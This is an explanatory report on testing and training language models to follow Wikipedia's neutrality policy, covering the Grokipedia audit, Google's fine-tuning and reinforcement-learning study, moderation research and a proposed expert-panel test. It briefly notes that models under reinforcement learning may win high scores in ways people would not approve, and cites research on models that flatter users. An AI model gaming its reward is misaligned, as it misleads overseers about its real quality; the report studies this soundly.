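Every judge, including Grok, the model behind Grokipedia, rated Wikipedia neutral more often than Grokipedia. But the ratings varied much more between judges than between encyclopedias. All four judges gave the same rating in only 24% of cases, although most disagreements were between neighboring points on the scale.

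The researchers also used experts' ratings of political parties on nine dimensions of ideology, such as economic policy, immigration, LGBT equality and populism. They gave each politician their party's scores to see whether the articles treated some ideologies more favorably than others. On a scale from −2 to 2, Grokipedia's articles were 0.22 points more favorable for each standard deviation that a party was further right on economic policy. Wikipedia's articles showed no significant difference on economic policy. Wikipedia's articles were 0.08 points more favorable for each standard deviation of greater party support for LGBT equality, while Grokipedia's were 0.10 points less favorable.

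The audit has no human ratings to compare with the models' ratings, as the researchers acknowledge. It also doesn't test due weight directly, because the models read each article without its sources. Their instructions defined a neutral article as one with no systematic positive or negative framing. The models could therefore mark an article as biased for accurately reflecting critical sources.

The same problem affects the results on ideology. If reliable sources treat one group of politicians more harshly, an article that follows those sources will too. Since both encyclopedias describe the same people, a difference in tone suggests that at least one departs from reliable sources, but the ratings cannot show which.

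The judges may not have relied much on the policy either. Deleting the definition of neutrality from the prompt left 86% of ratings the same. The researchers take this as evidence that their definition, which they based on Wikipedia's, did not favor Wikipedia. It also suggests that the ratings mostly reflect what the models already treated as neutral.

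## Does training on human judgements work better than supplying the policy text?

In the closest available comparison, training worked better than a one-sentence definition of neutrality, and combining them worked best. Researchers at Google trained a 2023 model on 300 scored answers, and another model then judged 99% of its answers neutral. But one sentence conveys much less than Wikipedia's policy, and the training answers followed a different standard, which leaves out most of due weight. Studies of content moderation suggest that training on thousands of past decisions can work better than supplying a written policy, but that a trained model may keep applying the old rules after a community changes them.

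### Three ways to train a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with good answers. For each pair, the training procedure calculates the probability the model assigns to each successive word of the good answer, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise those probabilities. After enough examples, the model tends to write similar answers to new questions. Because the model learns only by imitation, this method can't make use of bad answers.

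Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. A language model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains only two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. At a rank of 4, B has 4,000 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 4,000 columns, so training sets only 32,000 numbers. Training fewer numbers also makes the model less likely to memorize a small set of examples.

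In reinforcement learning, researchers first train a separate reward model to predict the score people would give an answer. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Bad answers are useful because the reward model learns from them what people score low. However, the main model may find ways to get high scores that people would not have approved of.

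### How Google collected its examples

Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) used all three methods in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Their four writers wrote 300 answers to questions on 89 topics that divide Americans, such as gun regulation, school uniforms and the death penalty. The writers, an atheist, a Catholic, a Jew and a Muslim, lived in Brazil, France and the United States. All four read the part of Wikipedia's policy that sets out the five principles.

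A writer gathered sources on a topic and drafted an answer of one or two paragraphs. Usually, two others on the team then criticized the draft. Most drafts went through one to three rounds of comments and revision. Some took up to five, so the team began dropping any answer that still lacked approval after two rounds. Some writers phoned or wrote to relatives and friends with radically different views to understand them better. Every writer reported distress or a loss of motivation at some point. The writers also wrote deliberately biased answers, some for views they held and some for views they opposed, and found these much faster and more enjoyable to write.

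Fourteen annotators, ten crowd workers and four experts at Google, scored the answers from 0 to 5. Each answer received between three and five scores, and an average of 3 or more counted as neutral. 172 answers were neutral, and 132 of those scored at least 4. The scale also covers how informative an answer is, so one that takes no side but tells the reader little scores between 2 and 3 and does not count as neutral.

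An individual annotator's verdict of neutral or not neutral matched the group's about 91% of the time, and three-quarters of the scores were within half a point of the average. These figures slightly overstate agreement, since each annotator's own score is part of the average. The deliberately biased answers also made agreement easier. Of the 300 answers, 88 scored 1 or less, meaning they gave only one perspective or used insulting language.

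### What training added

Hoffmann and colleagues started from PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. They tested it with and without a short instruction containing the policy's defining sentence. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on the 132 best answers, trained a reward model on all 300, and continued with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained versions in which every parameter could change.

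They tested each version on 1,190 questions, made by fitting 119 topics (the original 89 and 30 new ones) into ten templates such as "Tell me more about [topic]". Google's Gemini 1.5 judged whether each answer was neutral, and automatic judges also checked whether it included supporting details and whether it oversimplified. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed for neutrality and for detail.

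| Training | Definition in prompt | Neutral, original topics | Neutral, new topics | Detailed, original topics | Detailed, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 40 | 43 | 56 | 55 |
| None | Yes | 81 | 80 | 37 | 31 |
| LoRA | No | 92 | 90 | 51 | 61 |
| LoRA | Yes | 97 | 98 | 58 | 66 |
| LoRA, then reinforcement learning | No | 94 | 94 | 69 | 73 |
| LoRA, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 99 | 99 | 85 | 86 |
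| All parameters, fine-tuning | Yes | 95 | 92 | 80 | 54 |
| All parameters, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 97 | 95 | 84 | 63 |

The definition alone doubled PaLM 2's neutrality score, but it also led to fewer answers with supporting details, and the share that oversimplified rose from 37% to 58% on the original topics. LoRA training alone raised neutrality more than the definition did, and the definition still helped after training.

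Over all 1,190 questions, reinforcement learning raised the neutrality score from LoRA's 97.06% to 99.08%, cutting failures from 35 to 11. The share of answers with supporting details rose from 60.25% to 85.21%, and the share free of oversimplification from 68.74% to 91.43%. Hoffmann and colleagues chose LoRA for this comparison as the strongest alternative, but it was strongest only on neutrality. The version that used reinforcement learning on all its parameters gave supporting details about 79% of the time, and untrained PaLM 2 avoided oversimplifying 84% of the time when the reward model picked the best of ten answers. The gains over those two are six or seven points, compared with more than twenty over LoRA.

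Reinforcement learning also depended on the good examples. When the researchers skipped the LoRA step and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model gave neutral answers only 84% of the time, even with the definition. Using the reward model to pick the best of ten answers did slightly better.

The best version did as well on the 30 new topics as on the original ones, with no statistically significant difference on any measure. The versions with all their parameters trained did worse on new topics, especially at giving details. This is good evidence that the LoRA versions had learned a general way of answering instead of memorizing arguments. But the new topics, which included voter ID laws, gerrymandering and factory farming, were much like the old ones, and the ten templates were the same.

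### How far to trust the scores

Gemini 1.5 agreed with the annotators on 95% of the 300 human-written answers, so its 5% error rate was larger than the two-point gap in neutrality between LoRA and reinforcement learning. It also judged each answer without the sources, using the same defining sentence that the models received. It could recognize an answer that covered two sides but not check whether the coverage was proportionate.

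Six of the ten templates took a side, and some explicitly asked for one-sided arguments. When asked for points in favor of factory farming, PaLM 2 given the definition listed four, while the trained versions gave arguments for and against. The trained answers are better by Google's standard, but PaLM 2 did what the user asked, which partly explains its low scores. A chatbot company that lets users request one-sided arguments, as OpenAI does, might prefer PaLM 2's answers.

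The score for supporting details doesn't depend on whether the details are true. The best version of one answer said that the US tax authority had classified cryptocurrency as property in 2022, but it did so in 2014. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models invent things and that 300 examples are unlikely to fix this. On Wikipedia, a wrong date with no source would be worse than no date.

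The comparison is also weak evidence about supplying the full policy, because the untrained model received only one sentence, while the writers had read all five principles with their examples. More text might have closed part of the gap. In the noticeboard test described earlier, DeepSeek-V4 fixed about twice as many violations when it had the whole policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a study of content moderation, found that accuracy rose on average as the policy in the prompt became more detailed, though it also varied with wording and layout. PaLM 2 is also an old model, and current models follow instructions much better.

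### A different standard from Wikipedia's

Hoffmann and colleagues excluded any topic on which scientists had reached a consensus. Their examples therefore contain no case in which one view should get nearly all the space, so a model can't learn from them when to stop presenting two sides.

They also chose not to rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones. They wanted to reduce polarization by helping readers understand why people hold a view, so a peer-reviewed study and a widespread moral belief can appear on an equal footing. They acknowledge that this departs from an encyclopedia's aim. The choice brings their standard closer to Stray's equal approval, which also gives weight to a view because many people hold it.

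One answer about lowering the drinking age scored 4 out of 5, although it presented two main points of view by describing what "people think" on each side. Wikipedia's editors would call such phrases weasel words. The model learned to use them too. When asked about alternative medicine, one of the new topics, the best version wrote that some people believe it can be effective while others believe it is unproven or even harmful. It mentioned only afterwards that scientific evidence is lacking for many conditions. PaLM 2 with only the definition addressed the evidence sooner, noting in its second sentence that some of these practices are based on tradition instead of science.

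The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a written standard of neutrality from a few hundred careful examples. It doesn't show that a model can learn Wikipedia's standard this way, because the examples left out the part that is hardest to learn. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with answers written and scored by experienced Wikipedia editors, including some on settled questions.

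Rewarding neutrality too simply can make a model worse. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on models that flatter their users, describes a model trained to take no stance, with GPT-5-mini judging which answers endorsed an action. After training, a judge classified 96% of the model's answers as neutral on one set of prompts and 45% on another. The researchers call its behavior extremely undesirable because it had learned never to take a stance. On Wikipedia, such a model would constantly state facts as opinions.

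### Do people learn from corrections?

Wikipedia's editors also learn the policy partly from feedback, and *Mind Your POV* measured how well this works. The study counted words from ten lists that can signal bias, including Wikipedia's own list of words to watch. It compared up to 40 revisions of each article from before an editor added a neutrality tag with the first 40 after it. Words from nine of the ten lists became rarer after the tag. Words to watch fell by 5.4%, and strongly subjective words by 8.7%. The study excluded articles that the tagger went on to edit, so these declines don't just reflect taggers cleaning up the articles themselves.

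Individual editors changed much less. The researchers identified 4,378 people whose text someone else had corrected for neutrality, and compared up to 40 of their edits from before the correction with up to 40 from after it. After the correction, these editors used words from four of the ten lists somewhat less often. The largest drop was 13.5%, for negative words. The other six lists, including words to watch, showed no significant change. In 1,216 cases the people involved had also posted on a talk page around that time, but this made a significant difference only to negative words. Experienced editors used biased language less to begin with, but responded to correction no more than newcomers did.

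A likely explanation is that other people repaired the tagged articles. The tag is easy to see, and it puts the article on a list that volunteers work through. Wikipedia did not directly notify editors when someone corrected their wording, so many may never have known. The study also has limits. Word counts can't show whether an editor got better at attributing opinions or weighing views, and the articles came from an early 2013 snapshot.

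The editors in the study received 1.9 corrections each on average. With the settings that Hoffmann and colleagues report, LoRA training went through its 132 good answers nearly 400 times, and every pass changed the model automatically. So we can't conclude that models learn norms more readily than people.

### Learning from a community's past decisions

Writing new examples is slow, but communities already have huge archives of decisions. Whether a model learns more from those decisions than from a written policy seems to depend on how much of the standard the community has written down.

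In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied what people on Reddit like, a standard that is mostly unwritten. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 communities, half from the top 5% by votes and half from the bottom 70%, and had models predict which group each comment came from. Scores are the chance that a model ranks a popular comment above a less popular one, so guessing would give 50%. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 62% when given a description of the community and the comment being replied to. A far smaller model, trained separately on each community's votes, reached 74%.

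GPT-5-mini did worse than GPT-4o, even though it reasons before it answers. With simple prompts, the models rejected more than 80% of the comments that the communities had valued, often because they found them too short, too flippant or too rude. Goyal and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn such preferences from examples. But they had no detailed rules to put in their prompts, and votes also depend on timing and on how many people see a comment. The comments date from 2016 and 2017.

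The text of a detailed policy can work about as well as examples of past decisions, at lower cost. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models either the rules of the social network Bluesky or a set of its past moderation decisions, in both cases in the prompt. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.60 with the rules and 0.59 with the decisions. Only 27 of those posts broke the rules according to the researchers, too few for a difference of 0.01 to be meaningful, but using the decisions made the test 2.7 times as expensive. The detailed parts of the policy, including its exceptions, mattered most, raising F1 by up to 25% and roughly halving the number of posts that models flagged. Ashkinaze and colleagues had given their models only the headings of Wikipedia's policy.

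Training can still work better than supplying the policy text if there are enough good labels. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models that read a developer's policy and reason about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform these models. The Wikimedia Foundation chose a small fine-tuned classifier for Tone Check, which warns editors about promotional wording.

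Wikipedia's archives contain many editorial decisions, but researchers have concentrated on debates about deleting articles, where the outcome is clear and some editors name the policy they rely on. *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?* (2023) collected comments that name a policy, in English, German and Turkish. Someone familiar with Wikipedia read 100 of the English comments with the verdict and the policy removed, and tried to recover both. This person got the editor's position right 88% of the time, but picked the right policy from a list of 94 only 55% of the time. Editors' decisions may therefore be easier to learn than their reasons. The same could be true of neutrality edits, where an editor who writes "NPOV" in the summary might equally have cited verifiability.

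*Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) trained small models to read a whole deletion debate and predict its result. With eight possible results, such as keep, delete, merge and no consensus, the best model trained on the full English Wikipedia data scored an F1 of about 0.6. A method that needed only 100 labelled debates scored 0.65. Debates that ended in deletion were the easiest to predict. Debates that ended without consensus were very hard to predict, and the models often mistook them for "keep" or "delete". A model with this weakness would be bad at judging whether a claim is seriously contested.

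These models were given the editors' arguments, so they could predict a debate's outcome without having to assess the article. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke also ran a separate test on identifying which policy a comment relies on, but neutrality was not among the ten policies they kept for it. No published study appears to have trained a model on talk-page arguments about neutrality and compared it with the same model given the policy text.

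*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) points out that classifiers trained on past decisions tend to be black boxes, so it is hard to tell what patterns they rely on. This is another drawback for Wikipedia, where editors have to justify their changes to each other and can't argue with a bare score as they could with a criterion stated in words. The paper trained a more transparent model on Reddit moderators' decisions to extract their unwritten criteria, and it performed about as well as ChatGPT.

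### What happens when the rules change

A community can revise a written policy in minutes, and a model that receives the policy with each request gets the new version immediately. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents this as the main advantage of supplying the policy text. A model trained on human judgements needs further training to replace the old rule. *Before the Outrage* (2025), a survey of research on predicting antisocial behavior online, describes classifiers that quickly lose accuracy as language and norms diverge from their training data.

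Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, measured how a rule change at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, affected a model trained on moderators' earlier judgements. Moderators had sorted 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women into four levels of risk. Revised rules, which included new exceptions, changed the correct label for 20% of the posts. A model fine-tuned on the original labels had an average precision of 77% under the old rules and 65% under the new ones. The same model without fine-tuning, given the policy in its prompt, scored 50% and 46%. The fine-tuned model's lead therefore shrank from 27 percentage points to 19 when its training labels were out of date.

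The researchers' own system did best, with 85% before the change and 83% after. It keeps past decisions in a library outside the model. For each new post, it writes a structured description, finds the 16 most similar cases and takes a vote among the current labels of those that are similar enough. When the rules change, moderators relabel the affected cases and the model stays the same. The comparison favours this system because it used thousands of corrected labels, which somebody has to supply. A fine-tuned model could also have improved if the researchers had retrained it on those labels.

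Training a model on one fixed set of rules can make it worse at following another. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned to recognize its own categories of unsafe content. Given Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.24 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from. The researchers leave open how well models perform when a platform revises its rules.

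The problem is worse for Wikipedia's decisions about sources, which change much more often than the policy's principles. The principles have barely changed in years, so a model that has learned to remove "unfortunately" will remain useful. But a model trained on edits from before October 2020 would have learned to treat CNET as reliable, and could go on using articles that editors no longer accept. It makes more sense to keep decisions about sources in a list that the model checks, as editors do.

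*CoPE* (2025) combines the two approaches by training a small model on policies that contradict each other, so that the same text breaks one policy and complies with another. The model has to read the policy it is given because it can't succeed by memorizing which texts are bad. Researchers could try the same method on neutrality by pairing Wikipedia's policy with Google's version. The model would have to learn why an answer that gives equal space to medical researchers and believers in alternative medicine would pass under one and fail under the other.

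## How should expert editors test whether a model follows the policy?

A fair test would give a model and several experienced Wikipedia editors the same passages and sources, then check whether the model agrees with the editors about as often as they agree with each other. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Editors will disagree about some passages, so even a model that applied the policy as well as they do would not get a perfect score. It takes less effort to judge a model's work by asking lay readers or other models, or by checking whether its edits survive on Wikipedia, but text that breaks the policy can do well on any of these measures.

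### Is there a right answer?

Editors usually agree on obvious cases of editorializing, such as the word "unfortunately". In many other cases they have no agreed answer until they have argued about it, and some scholars think the policy depends on these arguments.

Reagle (2005) argues in *Is the Wikipedia Neutral?* that Wikipedia's editors understand neutrality more as a process than as an end result. They try to explain each other's views sympathetically, follow known rules, and accept arbitration when they cannot agree. An article may therefore be slanted today even though its editors are working as they should, and "reasonable people might disagree over a particular case". He later described neutrality and good faith toward other editors as complementary in *Good Faith Collaboration*.

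A model that gives one verdict on one sentence takes no part in the discussion between editors. A test could cover a little of that discussion by showing the model another editor's objection. A good editor changes their mind when the objection cites a better source, but not when it is merely forceful.

In *Wikipedia's "Neutral Point of View"*, Matei and Dobrescu (2011) studied Wikipedia's founding documents and discussions of the neutrality policy, and concluded that ambiguity is central to how the site makes policy. They attribute this ambiguity to a culture that welcomes many viewpoints and has no hierarchy to impose one reading. Columbia Journalism Review's *Happy Birthday Wikipedia* reports that most of the debates Matei and Dobrescu read on the policy's page ended without a resolution, but objects that Wikipedia does resolve conflicts over policy, through an elaborate set of procedures.

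Editors can leave a general question open and still agree on what one article should say, so testers should ask them about particular passages. Asking a panel what "seriously contested" means in general would probably start another endless debate.

The right answer can also change while the policy's wording stays nearly the same. Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, followed the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism between 2001 and 2020. Steinsson rated each version on a five-step scale, from treating a fringe view as normal to rejecting it in Wikipedia's voice. The articles clearly tended to move toward rejection, and none moved the other way. The article on homeopathy once reported what advocates and critics said. By 2020, its first line called homeopathy a pseudoscience in Wikipedia's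 voice.

Steinsson's explanation is that the losers of early disputes left. Editors who wanted firm statements against fringe views won many of these disputes, helped by rulings from Wikipedia's elected arbitrators on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006. Their opponents became discouraged or received sanctions, and the winners grew in number and experience. Some of the winners helped write new guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical sources between 2005 and 2008.

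The 63 articles show why a test needs recent verdicts, though they cannot show whether editors also changed how they handle ordinary disputes. An editor in 2004 and an editor in 2020 could have given opposite verdicts on the same sentence about homeopathy, and both could have been right by the practice of the time. The model also needs the later guidelines, because editors now use them to interpret the neutrality policy.

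### The charge that editors are biased

Wikipedia's critics can use Steinsson's account to argue that if the editors who would have objected have left, agreement among the rest shows only that they share an interpretation, not that it is fair. Sanger, the co-founder who objects to due weight, makes this criticism most fully, arguing that many later editors repudiated neutrality entirely. Elon Musk has accused the site of a "leftward drift" and sometimes calls it "Wokepedia" (Institute of Network Cultures, *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality*, 2025). In 2024 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, reported that Wikipedia's articles associate more negative sentiment with public figures on the right than on the left.

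One reply is that the negative sentiment may come from the sources, but critics also consider the choice of sources biased. Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to ask separately whether news organizations covered a subject unevenly and whether editors chose unevenly from balanced coverage, since each problem needs a different remedy.

Another reply is that editors with opposing views correct each other. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which articles became more moderate in tone as they received more edits, and in which politically mixed groups of editors produced better articles. They also cite evidence that bias on US politics fell steadily over Wikipedia's first ten years. But that evidence comes from counting phrases typical of one party or the other, and this method could not detect bias in the 60% of US politics articles that contained none of the phrases on the list.

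A third reply, from Steinsson, is that the change made a dubious source of information increasingly reliable. Sanger would answer that a reliable source can still be biased.

Testing a model against expert editors measures whether it applies the policy as the community now does. It cannot settle this argument, because a model that matched the editors perfectly would also reproduce any slant they have. Researchers can make the panel harder to dismiss by recruiting editors with different political views and publishing the results for each group. They would have to ask editors about their politics, since Johnson and colleagues report that the subjects people edit are only weakly related to their ideology. Many editors may not answer. In the survey that Johnson and colleagues consider the best example, 118 of 500 did.

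### How far do trained coders agree?

The best available figures come from *Wiki-Pie* (Hwang and TeBlunthuis, March 2026). The project is building a dataset of edits in which someone used one of English Wikipedia's three core content policies. An edit *invokes* a policy if the editor refers to it, for instance by writing "weasel" in the edit summary. It *enacts* a policy if it clearly makes the article comply better with the policy, whether or not the editor mentions it.

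Three undergraduate research assistants did the coding. After the team studied the policy, each assistant coded a sample of 200 edits alone. The team then met to discuss the disagreements, clarified its instructions and started another round. The table shows how well the coders agreed after the latest round for each policy.

| Policy | Rounds | Agreement on invocation | Agreement on enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
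| Neutrality | 4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Verifiability | 5 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

These figures are values of Gwet's AC, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The formula is:

AC = (pₐ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the share of edits the coders agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" verdicts.

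Suppose two coders read 100 edits. They agree that 4 enact the policy and 90 do not, and disagree about the other 6. Their raw agreement is 94%. Of their 200 verdicts, 14 are "yes", so π is 0.07 and pₑ is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.13. AC is (0.94 − 0.13) ÷ (1 − 0.13), or 0.93.

Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, would be only about 0.54 for these coders. It estimates chance agreement from how often the coders said "yes" and "no". Since 93% of their verdicts were "no", they would agree on about 87% of edits by chance alone, which leaves little room for them to do better. Hwang and TeBlunthuis chose AC because most edits neither invoke nor clearly enact the policies. The choice is reasonable, but AC is more lenient when one verdict is much more common than the other, so its values aren't directly comparable with alphas from other studies.

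An AC of 0.71 means that two coders agreed on about 80% of edits if a fifth of their verdicts were "yes", or about 86% if half were. That is fairly good agreement, but the coders needed four rounds of practice to reach it, and it is well below the figure for verifiability. Coders can usually tell easily whether someone added a citation. For neutrality, they had to decide whether an edit removed slant or only improved poor style, and they often needed to look at the edits before and after it. Another round of practice might narrow the gap.

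The coders were members of a research team, and nobody has measured how well a panel of Wikipedia's editors would agree on the same edits. Experienced editors might agree more than the coders did, because they know how the community has settled similar cases, or less, because they haven't written shared instructions together. People who train together can also agree on a reading that the community would reject. Hwang and TeBlunthuis plan to ask community members for feedback on their instructions, which would help detect this.

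### What lay readers preferred

Ashkinaze and colleagues wanted to have people judge GPT-4's rewrites, in addition to counting the words it changed. They acknowledge that a large group of Wikipedia editors would have been ideal but is hard to assemble. Instead, they recruited 147 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

Each participant read an introduction to neutral language on Wikipedia, practised on three examples with feedback, and then completed ten comparisons. Each comparison showed a biased sentence and two rewrites with the changes marked. A Wikipedia editor had written one rewrite, and GPT-4 had written the other using either the direct or the critique-first method. GPT-4 was also told to change as few words as possible. The order was random, and participants didn't know who had written which. They chose the rewrite they thought made the sentence more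 neutral, said whether each one added or removed other information, and chose the more fluent one.

The table shows how often they preferred GPT-4's version to the editor's.

| GPT-4's method | More neutral | More fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 70% | 65% |
| Critique first | 69% | 57% |

Participants had to choose one version even when they saw no difference. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 20 people, who could also answer that the two were about equally neutral. They gave that answer 21% of the time, but still chose GPT-4's version much more often than the editor's. Careless answers don't explain the preference either, since participants who got all three practice examples right chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 75% of the time.

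Better prose may explain part of it. In the earlier sentence about a language of Java, the editor left the ungrammatical phrase "because they think out of date". GPT-4's direct rewrite fixed the grammar but turned the stated reason into a guess. A lay reader would easily notice that the sentence was smoother, but couldn't tell without the source whether the new meaning was wrong.

Fluency is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-4's lead on fluency was much smaller with the critique-first method, while its lead on neutrality hardly changed. But the same people answered both questions about the same pair of sentences, so liking one version overall could have affected both answers. Correcting the grammar of both versions before showing them would help separate judgments of neutrality from judgments of fluency.

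Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that their participants resemble Wikipedia's readers more than its editors. The result is useful evidence that GPT-4's rewrites look neutral to the public, but weak evidence that they comply with the policy, because much of the policy concerns what the sources say and the participants saw no sources.

### What Wikibench adds

*Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows how a panel of editors could work. Wikibench is a tool that lets Wikipedia's editors build datasets for testing AI while they do their usual work on the site. In a one-week trial, 12 editors labelled 757 edits, marking each as damaging or not and as made in good or bad faith. The same procedure could be used to collect labels about neutrality, which the trial didn't cover.

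Each editor labels the edit individually and says whether they have low confidence in their label. The edit also has a shared label, which is meant to reflect the consensus. It starts as the first editor's label, and any editor can change it or discuss it on a talk page. Kuo and colleagues chose not to set it by majority vote, in keeping with Wikipedia's norms. The dataset keeps the individual labels, so it also shows how much the editors disagreed about each edit.

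The confidence ratings help explain that disagreement. When editors disagree, the case is probably ambiguous if they are unsure, but if they are confident, they probably hold different views of the rule. In one such case, an editor split a link in two. Some participants called the change damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others thought it made the text easier to read and pointed out that the guideline wasn't strictly mandatory.

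Kuo and colleagues also checked whether discussion improved the labels. They took 33 edits where Wikibench's shared label differed from an older label given by a single editor. Five other editors then discussed them without seeing either label, and their consensus usually matched Wikibench's. The sample is small, but the result supports using several editors and letting them discuss the edits.

Wikibench let editors see other people's labels on an edit's page before adding their own, which may have made them agree more. A test that uses Wikibench for a human baseline should collect each editor's label privately before opening the discussion.

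### A test, step by step

The following design combines Wikibench's procedure with advice from Johnson and colleagues, and adds a few safeguards.

1. Choose the passages. Researchers should draw them from several subjects, including settled science, live controversies and biographies, and include plenty of ordinary passages that nobody has disputed. The passages should be newer than the model's training data, so that the model cannot have seen how editors resolved them. Searching edit summaries for "NPOV" is not enough. Hwang and TeBlunthuis estimate that only 30% of edits that enact the verifiability policy mention it, and the same may be true of neutrality.
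2. Supply the evidence. The model and the editors should get the whole article, its sources, the neutrality policy and the guidelines that go with it. Judging weight also requires important sources that the article leaves out, so someone outside the panel should search for them. Researchers should remove any talk-page discussion that gives away the answer.
3. Collect several verdicts. Five experienced editors who have not worked on the article should judge each passage privately and rate their confidence. They should then discuss it and record a consensus, or record that they could not reach one.
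4. Hide who wrote what. If the task is rewriting, editors should see the model's version and a human editor's version in random order, with the same corrections to grammar in both. They should be able to answer that the versions are equally good or that neither complies.
5. Ask about each principle separately. A single verdict of "biased" doesn't reveal whether the fault is an opinion stated as fact, a missing attribution or false balance. Judges should also mark the words at fault and give a reason, since a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason.
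6. Give another editor the same task. This editor should not be on the panel, and should work from the same material as the model. Comparing both with the panel shows how close the model comes to ordinary expert performance.

There can be more than one right way to divide an article's space, as in the example of the ruined city. For questions about weight, unlike those about wording, the panel should therefore set an acceptable range, and the model should pass if its answer falls within that range.

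If three editors think a claim needs attribution and two do not, a model that sides with the two has not clearly made a mistake. Researchers should therefore report separate scores for passages where the panel agreed and passages where it split. For the split passages, they could ask the model to predict how many editors would object. Predicting a split would show a better grasp of the case than a confident answer either way.

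Johnson and colleagues recommend using more than one measure and reporting all of them, because no single measure captures neutrality. They also urge researchers to describe their plans publicly on Meta-Wiki, the site where Wikimedia's volunteers coordinate their work, and to publish their data and code. Editors could then object to a badly chosen passage before it affects the results. A test in English would apply only to the English Wikipedia, since other language editions interpret and enforce the policy in their own ways.

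### How many passages and how many editors?

The 300 sentences in the detection experiment were too few to rank models with similar scores. The standard error of a percentage measures how much it would vary between random samples. It equals √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of items. With 300 items and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that.

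Distinguishing two models takes many more items. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and another 65%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% threshold for significance. If each model gets its own set of passages, the number needed for each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

Here 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

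Giving both models the same passages is much more efficient, because the comparison then depends only on passages that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If those make up 15% of the total, about 470 passages are enough. With five editors per passage, that is 2,350 verdicts. Kuo and colleagues paid each of five validators $90 for an estimated three hours' work on 33 edits. At that rate, the verdicts would cost about $6,400 and take a little over 210 hours. Reading sources would add a lot to both, but a company that trains models could easily afford it and would probably have more trouble finding enough willing editors.

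Adding more judges cannot make up for testing too few passages. The lay readers in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment made ten comparisons each, but all the comparisons were based on the same 44 sentences. Results for a different 44 sentences could differ by more than the published margins of error suggest.

Relying on one editor's verdict per passage causes another problem. Suppose that a single editor gives the same verdict as the panel 85% of the time. A model that *always* matched the panel would score only 85% against that editor's verdicts, because it would lose a point each time the editor departed from the panel. For other models, the expected score is:

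score = m × e + (1 − m) × (1 − e)

Here m is how often the model matches the panel and e is how often the single editor does. The second term covers cases where both disagree with the panel and therefore agree with each other. The formula assumes that verdicts are yes or no and that the model and the editor make unrelated mistakes. The table shows the results when e is 85%.

| How often the model matches the panel | Its score against single editors |
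|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 85% | 74.5% |
| 75% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 50% |

The second row also applies to people. Two editors who each match the panel 85% of the time would agree with each other on only 74.5% of passages. A model that scored 74.5% on a test like the WNC could therefore be as good as a typical editor, even though it would appear to get a quarter of the answers wrong.

Ashkinaze and colleagues examined only one kind of label error. They simulated the effect of the 5.6% of edits in the corpus that had nothing to do with bias, and average accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The simulation did not cover sentences that another editor would have judged differently, which could be much more common.

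Noisy labels also make differences between models harder to detect. If one model matches the panel 85% of the time and another 75%, the measured gap shrinks from ten points to seven when single editors supply the answers. Detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many passages.

Adding editors reduces the noise quickly. If five editors each had an 85% chance of agreeing with a much larger panel, and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority verdict would match the panel's 97% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because editors who share an outlook tend to make the same mistakes.

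### Using models as judges

A model can judge thousands of rewrites in the time an editor takes to judge a few. But to judge whether a rewrite complies, the model has to detect violations, and older models did that little better than chance. Newer models are more capable, but the four model judges in the Grokipedia audit often disagreed, so if a study had used only one of them, its conclusions would have depended heavily on which one.

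Hwang and TeBlunthuis tested Qwen-2.5-72B, a medium-sized open model, as a coder for their dataset. It identified edits that enact the verifiability policy with 72% precision and 88% recall, measured against the majority of the three human coders. They report no figures for neutrality, on which the human coders agreed less.

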